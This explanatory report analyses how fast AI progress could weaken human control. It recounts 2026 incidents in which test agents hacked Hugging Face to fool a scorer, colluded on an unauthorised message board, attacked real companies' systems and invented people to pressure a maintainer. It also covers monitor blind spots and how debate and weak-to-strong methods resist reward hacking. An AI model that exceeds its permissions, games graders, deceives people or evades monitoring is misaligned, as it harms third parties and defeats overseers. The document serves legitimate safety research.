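### What a laboratory still needs from outside

The best counter-reply is that AI research may depend on revenue from existing models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, economic feedback loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. If a software explosion cannot get far on fixed chips, the company also needs this slower loop, and even small delays in selling models would hold back its research.

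However, a company can earn revenue by selling last year's model while keeping its newest for research. Investors may also pay in advance for progress they believe in, as they have so far. The need for revenue would therefore restrain a short takeoff much less than one that lasted many years and needed successive generations of data centres. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half.

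The second part of the counter-reply separates capability from power, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines as the ability to change one's surroundings. An extremely capable system in a data centre has little power until it gains access to money, machines or people's cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can restrict that access, for example by giving each system only the permissions its task requires.

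Slow adoption most effectively delays the effects of AI systems that wait for permission to act. No customer had adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Breaking into a company's computers is a much smaller effect than running factories or an army, but the incident shows that an AI system can affect the world before anyone has chosen to deploy it there.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have less of an advantage in some important abilities than many people fear. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting questions from May to August 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems statistically tied with ten professional forecasters, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals had led by 20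 points in spring 2025. A tie is still consistent with the forecasting prediction, but AI caught up so quickly that the prediction now looks less likely to hold.

### Where friction slows a takeoff

Practical delays would slow a takeoff in economic output the most. Under Christiano's definition, even a slow takeoff means that world output doubles in four years. Firms everywhere would have to build, reorganise and hire differently, and no evidence on adoption suggests they could do this in months. Technologies that depend on clinical trials or new factories would also take years, even with superhuman designers.

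A takeoff that depended on more and better chips would face delays in construction, power supply and finance, so it would probably take several years. Outsiders could also see much of it coming, because data centres are large and power companies know who is asking for electricity.

A software explosion on existing chips avoids nearly all of these delays, including slow adoption by customers. If anything slows it, the cause will probably be within AI research, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or tasks that AI still can't do. Rules could also slow that research, for example by requiring safety checks before a company uses a new model in its own research.

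Friction can even make matters worse when it slows defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. The slower those steps are compared with design, the longer people would remain exposed.

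## Why rapid progress could weaken human control

An AI system can improve very quickly without anyone losing control of it. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours, but it still only played board games, and only when its developers ran it. Fast progress leads to loss of control only if both AI systems sometimes do things that people would want to stop and people become less able to notice and stop them. Speed mainly affects the second condition.

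### Systems that acted against their instructions

The best evidence that current AI systems sometimes do things nobody wanted comes from tests of hacking ability in 2026. In each case, the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while working on hacking problems, some of which may have been unsolvable. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist report that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents had already found a way to cheat on their tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their answers so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical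 and outside their task. A few refused, but more than 90% of those active on the board as the attack gathered pace took part.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack gained the agents nothing, because the company's scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board. OpenAI blames the attack on a habit of cheating that training had reinforced, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals.

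It remains uncertain why the agents started communicating. OpenAI suspects the habit spread from training in which it let agents work together, but outsiders cannot test this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on one week in July, and OpenAI could redact their report. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves and search the training data. OpenAI has also not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

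Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

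Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. Anthropic replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. It wrote in its reasoning that it was, but its actions were consistent with knowing that it was not.

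The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience in July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 (21% of its runs) and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its runs). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

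AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and some runs wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

### How far the incidents can be generalised

These cases show that current agents, given a hard task and plenty of time, will sometimes break rules, deceive people and work together without permission. They are not evidence that AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own. Some OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, but their shared goal was still to pass the test.

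The cases are also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because the rate varies greatly with the situation. Anthropic's initial search of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated conditions like those of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

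Ordinary safeguards also make a large difference. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into the company's infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. But milder misconduct does happen outside tests. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to get the decision reversed.

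AI systems do not necessarily become less obedient as they become more capable. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try more often. It attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. Anthropic's newer models also took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulations, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

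However, the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. The result does not show how they would behave towards real targets. A more capable model that misbehaved at the same rate could also do more damage. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

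### Agents that reason about their grader

The agents in the Hugging Face attack spent much of their effort working out how a scorer would judge them. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how training or testing works in order to get a higher reward. Some agents had read the test's published paper and code, and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they found it by the intended method. In many cases, agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer.

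This matters for control because developers judge a model largely by how it behaves when it is graded. A model that has learned to please graders could do well on tests and behave differently elsewhere. The agents in this incident ran under reduced safeguards, so their behaviour does not show how strong the tendency is in released products.

### Review that falls behind

If AI systems produce more work than people can read, some faults will get through. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, for example, a first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic used Claude instead of people to read these, which would have taken one person about 770 working years at ten minutes each.

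Detection can also be slow. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 11 days after its agents set up the message board used in the attack. If AI progress were twelve times as fast, those 11 days would contain more than four months of progress at today's pace. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those findings were. One of Anthropic's incidents dated from January, but the company did not find it until August.

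One possible safeguard is to have machines review work as fast as other machines produce it. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. A later trial found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says of all the incidents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

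This reply is convincing for the 2026 incidents, because the companies failed to watch, rather than watching and being unable to keep up. But automated review works only as well as the reviewer. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify its environment as simulated.

### People who lose practice

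Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults. The opportunity is already shrinking, because Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and someone who sets the task and reads the result sees few of the choices made in between.

The evidence for lost expertise is much weaker. The developers who turned down METR's trial did not want to work without AI, which shows a preference rather than a decline in skill. Still, the AISI incident suggests what people could lose. A human maintainer stopped the harmful code, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success.

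One objection is that people have handed over technical details before without losing control. Few programmers can check the machine code that their compilers produce, but this rarely matters because compilers are reliable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that for years researchers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

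That is reassuring as long as the tools can be trusted. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the record of what they had done, which a compiler does not do. Speed makes the problem worse because training a human expert takes years. If AI methods changed completely every few months, even researchers who kept practising might not understand the systems they had to check.

### Flaws that pass to successors

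When AI systems help build their successors, a fault in one generation can affect the next. Ord worries that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. Corruption could also happen by accident. For example, an AI system might write the practice problems for its successor and grade the answers. If its grading rewards some kind of cheating, the successor learns to cheat, and may then overlook the same cheating when it trains the next system.

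Models can already help reinforce their own faults during training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

To shape later models deliberately, a model would have to reason about the effects of its own training. If a model with a bad goal behaved well in training only to avoid correction, training would leave the goal in place. Metagaming is a step towards such reasoning, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test, a much more limited aim than shaping later models.

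The best evidence against this step is that nobody has caught a leading model sabotaging its successors. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Anthropic also found that one fault, biased reasoning, had generally become less common in its released models over time.

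Repeated testing gives some protection too. If each generation's tests had an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, the fault would go undetected through five generations only about 3% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a company that reuses its tests will tend to miss the same faults again, and a fast sequence of models leaves little time to write new tests.

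### Fewer warnings between releases

Ord fears that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from moderately capable systems. The events of 2026 show how useful that chance can be. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring in many more of its experiments.

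Learning from a warning takes time, though. OpenAI's agents posted their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and the company published its full report three and a half months later, on 26 August. If progress were twelve times faster, AI would have advanced in that time by as much as it does in about three and a half years at today's rate, and the lessons might no longer apply to the newest systems.

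A developer whose public releases differ greatly in capability may still improve its models in small steps internally, and it could examine each step and stop at any point. Outsiders would miss most of the warning signs, but the company would miss them only if it did not look or its tests were poor. The tests are a weakness, since Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. Competition also makes it harder to stop. OpenAI says its response delayed its research and cost a lot.

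### Safety work that lags

Ord also expects AI to speed up capability development more than safety research, discussion within companies or society's ability to respond. This seems plausible because AI improves fastest at tasks with clear scores, and a system's safety is often hard to score. Discussion takes time because people have to understand the question and agree on an answer.

But AI also speeds up some safety research, as it did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. How much more AI could help is a separate question from whether safety work has to keep exact pace.

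*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares what AI systems can do with what people and institutions can control. It points out that a widening gap between the two does not in itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have enough margin to absorb it for a while. However, even a constant gap may already be dangerous.

Suppose a company can monitor ten times as many agent runs as it carries out, but the number of runs triples each year while monitoring capacity only doubles. The company could still check every run for more than five and a half years. If runs tripled and capacity doubled every month instead, it could do so for less than six months. Monitoring would lag by the same proportion in both cases, but people would have far less time to fix the problem in the second.

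### What "unchecked without oversight" could mean

The phrase "unchecked without oversight" can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that serious errors would go unnoticed if nobody watched. The 2026 incidents support this claim well, because OpenAI's agents worked together for days on tests that the company was not properly monitoring.

A stronger claim is that no other check would be enough. Good behaviour by the models, rival systems, scarce hardware, markets and the law might all restrain AI. Establishing the claim would require showing that these checks would fail even together.

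Whether oversight can keep up with rapid progress depends on how well people can supervise systems much more capable than they are, and on whether supervision improves as models do. The speed of progress alone therefore does not prove the strongest claim, that oversight must fail because people cannot supervise such systems. That claim also undermines any call for more oversight, since there would be little point in improving something certain to fail.

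### Checks other than oversight

Well-aligned models would be the best alternative, because they would behave properly even when nobody was watching. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, but they were too few to prevent it. Alignment is also hard to confirm without oversight, because for now developers learn whether a model is well aligned mainly by watching and testing it.

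Rival AI systems might restrain one another. Chan and colleagues suggest that checks on power could survive if capabilities spread widely, and cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. But if AI progress were twelve times faster, a company that kept its discoveries private would gain on its rivals, in those four months, what would take four years at today's pace. They think existing checks between states and companies work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else.

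People also can't count on AI systems to oppose one another. Two different OpenAI models cooperated in the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". In AISI's tests, one agent left public offers of help for others working on the same problem, and later agents used what it had left.

Hardware limits can restrain agents even when nobody notices the agents. Activity in the Hugging Face attack fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. It also fell because the agents had failed to learn anything useful about the scorer. Limits on running time are therefore useful, but more capable systems might get around them by finding computers elsewhere.

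Markets punish failures that customers can see. An AI company whose agents attack other businesses may lose customers and investors and have to pay for repairs, which gives it a reason to be careful. But customers don't see most of what happens inside a laboratory, and Chan and colleagues note that automating AI research offers a major competitive advantage. If rivals seem likely to automate it first, the market may reward a company for taking the risk.

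Laws can impose limits that competition would otherwise push companies to abandon, but regulators have to know when a company has broken them. Current reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify what companies must report. A law requiring outside inspection would itself be a form of oversight.

Several of these checks therefore work only if somebody notices a problem, because customers, judges and rival companies cannot respond to a hidden error. The main exceptions are aligned models and firm limits on computing power. If developers could guarantee either, it would be false that only oversight would be enough. They cannot currently guarantee either, so the claim is reasonable for today's safeguards, but it has not been shown that no other safeguard could ever be enough.

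### Uneven skills and faster defence

More hopefully, dangerous abilities may not all arrive together. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. A system that could break into computers but could not plan years ahead, raise money or win people's cooperation would struggle to stay beyond human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists access, persistence and strategic competence alongside capability among the conditions for an autonomous AI system to cause a catastrophe.

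Hacking is one of the skills AI systems are acquiring early, and the barriers that contain these systems are mostly software. The 2026 incidents did not require AI that was better than people at everything. Uneven progress makes the most extreme outcomes less likely in the near term, but companies still have to manage agents that are unusually good at getting past computer security.

The same skills can help defenders. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields, because AI can speed up both. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to continuously attack its barriers in simulation and find weaknesses first. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

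Defenders still have to use these tools and act on what they find. OpenAI's monitors did not help in July because nobody had applied them to the tests. The company now expects its staff to pause a suspicious experiment after the most severe alerts, unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents that work much faster than people could do a lot in that time. In the longer term, OpenAI wants software to shut down the most dangerous activity automatically, which would remove the delay but leave the decision to another automated system.

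## Methods for supervising systems more capable than their overseers

Developers train language models partly on scores that people or other AI models give their answers, and this training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This rewards whatever looks right to the rater. If the rater can't judge the work, a model can raise its score by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate.

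In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using ratings from a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The ratings kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The researchers could see the fall in accuracy only because they had the correct answers, and on a task without them, the rising ratings would have looked like progress.

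### When checking is easier than producing

Methods of scalable oversight mostly rely on the hope that verifying a solution is easier than finding one, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras put it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

Computer-checked proofs are a nearly perfect example of work that is easier to check than to produce. Finding a proof may take mathematicians decades, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a small program can mechanically confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Even an AI system far more capable than its overseers can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the program has a bug. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

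Research strategies are much harder to check. Suppose an AI system advises a company to spend two years' worth of chips on a new kind of model. To judge that advice, a reviewer would need to know how likely the idea is to work and what the alternatives might achieve, which takes nearly as much expertise as devising the strategy. Waiting for the result takes years, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff could tell that the designs were useless, but picking the best of several excellent ones would be harder.

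On some tasks, a finished answer can look fine to a person but contain a subtle flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training AI systems to point out such flaws. But a criticism may itself be mistaken, so another system should be able to answer it, and the critic should be able to reply.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, and training reinforces the behavior that wins. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

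If two systems debate where someone should go on holiday, one might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until it reaches a point that is easy to settle, rather than weigh everything that matters in a holiday. This favours the truth only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether that holds in each setting as an open question.

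The main theoretical result in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without a debate, such a judge can verify answers only to questions in the class NP, those whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. If two perfect players debate in front of it, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

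Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can achieve this. Suppose one system, Alice, states how many primes there are up to 2^30 (about a billion). The judge has no quick way to check the total. Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her claim about the upper half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a wrong half. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge needs only a little arithmetic and one test of whether that number is prime, instead of a billion tests.

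The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies its own test correctly. Real models and people meet none of these conditions, so Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Later theorems don't require unlimited computing power, but according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they still treat human judgments as defining what is correct. So they can't show what happens when people make mistakes.

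### Breaking a task into parts

In *amplification*, which Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the replies. For example, someone reviewing a long safety report could ask one copy to check the statistics in each chapter and another to look for contradictions between chapters. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. The person can use copies of the new assistant to take on harder questions, and the process repeats.

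*Recursive reward modelling*, from the same year, applies a similar idea to ratings. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, so that it can supply ratings during training. People first use one to train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those assistants then help people rate harder work, and the assisted ratings train the next reward model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement.

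*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) points out a weakness in each method. Amplification relies on people to divide up the task, and they may not know how to divide one that is beyond them. In recursive reward modelling, errors may pass from one level to the next. If each level had an independent 95% chance of preserving a sound judgement, the judgement would survive five levels 77% of the time and ten levels 60% of the time. Both methods can also miss faults in how the parts fit together, such as a conflict between two proposals that are each sensible alone.

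A related method, process supervision, rates each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where individual steps can often be checked. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, it is too early to rank such methods for open-ended work.

### AI-written critiques

A simpler aid is for an AI system to give the overseer a list of the faults it finds in a piece of work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. The studies don't establish which effect will be larger as models become more capable.

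### Weak-to-strong training

In *weak-to-strong training*, a weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The hope is that the strong model will learn what the labels were meant to capture instead of copying the weak model's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

performance gap recovered = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

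The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or two thirds. A student that only matched its supervisor would have recovered none of them.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it may already be capable of the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. It also helps if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, since the correct rule is then easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. Consistent mistakes, such as always preferring longer answers, are more dangerous because the student can learn them as easily as the correct rule.

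Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. They showed that training a strong model on a weaker model's labels could bring out abilities the weaker model lacked. The capability gap was real because the models differed in strength, so the researchers didn't have to create one by withholding information from the weaker model.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the Anthropic experiment in which AI agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two researchers. That experiment also used a real gap, though between two very small models. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. One successful method kept only the half of the labels that best fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples.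 Another trained the student on the labels its supervisor was most confident about before adding the rest.

A method that uses the student's own knowledge to filter out its supervisor's mistakes depends on that knowledge being good. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new subjects, the better one worked on both mathematics and programming. The other relied heavily on the student's unaided guesses and failed on programming, where those guesses were much weaker. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, one of the agents' best methods raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance.

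The 97% figure is also a poor guide to supervising systems beyond human ability, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see how each scored against the correct labels. Nobody would have those labels for a task that people cannot judge.

### Experiments that hide information from the judge

For years researchers had no AI systems that were clearly better than people at arguing about hard questions, so they gave the debaters an advantage by hiding information from the judge. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

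*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of debate with language models. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story, but a tool showed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. After three rounds, the judge picked one of the two answers. For comparison, the researchers tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

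| Judge | Accuracy unaided | With one consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments in each round, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the true answer, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates about hidden stories also made the judge more accurate.

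A judge who hasn't read a story mainly needs evidence from it, which debaters can supply with verified quotations. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning. With a difficult proof, the judge may have every line and still not understand it.

### Experiments with a real capability gap

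A 2024 study by Kenton and others at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller when nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate also did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

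Consultancy can also be too easy to beat. If a model is right 90% of the time and argues for the answer it believes, a judge who always trusts it is also right 90% of the time. If the experimenter makes the same model defend a wrong answer in half the cases, that judge is right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported no known published test in which an oversight method had given human judges an advantage over *open consultancy*, where a frontier model argues for the answer it prefers.

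Elasky and colleagues made that fairer comparison with AI judges. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct, with or without a critic. The critic was the same model as the solver and could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, scored from 0 to 100 with equal weight given to correct and incorrect solutions.

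| Task | Stronger model, with its solo success rate | Judge, with its solo success rate | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

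Only the three gains of 14 points or more were statistically significant. The first of these halved when the researchers used simpler instructions.

Critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The size of the gap between the two models doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3.5-35B was 13 points better than Qwen3-4B at solving problems, yet its critiques didn't help. Five pairs of models are too few to establish these conditions as a rule, but a company could test for both before relying on a critic.

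The first critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. When critics helped, they mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. This is more useful than stopping judges from rejecting correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro and colleagues, who tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the safety of "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. No information was withheld from the participants, so the gap between them and the model came from its greater knowledge. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve with a single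 consultant who argued for an assigned answer.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final figure is only a little better than guessing between two options. The experiment also deliberately included many people who started with a wrong belief about the subject, so some of the gain came from correcting those beliefs. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been chance.

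The capability gaps in all these experiments are small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligent system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that oversight succeeds less often as the gap widens.

### Using debate to train models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have tested only whether it helps a judge assess finished models. Training is a harder test, because it gives the debaters thousands of opportunities to find the judge's weaknesses.

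One version of the Google DeepMind experiment with the impersonated judge used debate. One copy of the model solved a problem, another copy argued that the solution was wrong, and the weaker judge decided. Training rewarded the solver for convincing the judge and the critic for preventing that. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer than without debate, and the solver stopped impersonating the judge.

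At its best, the model trained without a critic answered 72.6% of new problems correctly, compared with 74.7% for the model trained with one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The judge itself could solve only 66.7% of the problems. If the gap is measured from that level, as in weak-to-strong training, the model without a critic recovered 56% of it at its peak and the model with a critic recovered 76%.

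That accuracy held up matters more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, developers would have to stop training at the right moment, which they couldn't identify on a task without known answers. This was also a real, though small, capability gap between two models of the same family.

In early runs of debate, the critic learned to write such long critiques that it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also made it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error. They think critics in current versions of debate would exploit the judge unless developers add limits of this kind.

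A further test raises doubts about whether truth has a natural advantage. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to reward the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a LessWrong post, reported a similar mix of results from a smaller experiment, in which copies of a 30-billion-parameter model debated mathematics problems before an 8-billion-parameter judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In one version, it first agreed with the solver, then attacked the solution in the last statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's answers kept improving.

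A judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful for training, because training depends on which answers do better than others. If the judge rejected 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, it would still accept correct solutions four times as often as wrong ones. But its verdicts would be nearly useless to a company deciding which systems were safe. The published results also come from a single run of each method.

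In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a programming problem and choosing the one most likely to win. When they used only a judge, this method selected more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critic prevented this, but the test covered only ten programming problems.

### Arguments too long to check

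A dishonest debater may be able to win without making a claim the opponent can disprove. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which must be wrong, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can work out which. In ordinary debate, Bob must choose one step to challenge, with a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. This is the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which arose naturally in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

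One possible fix is to make Alice write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism. That would take a great deal of work for a large piece of software, and it would give up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge and debaters can concentrate on one disputed point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's claim. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

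In the 100-step example, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the chances were independent, the whole argument would have about a 37% chance of being sound. Alice can't show that any single estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Bob therefore wins, and training discourages such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover with roughly similar computing power.

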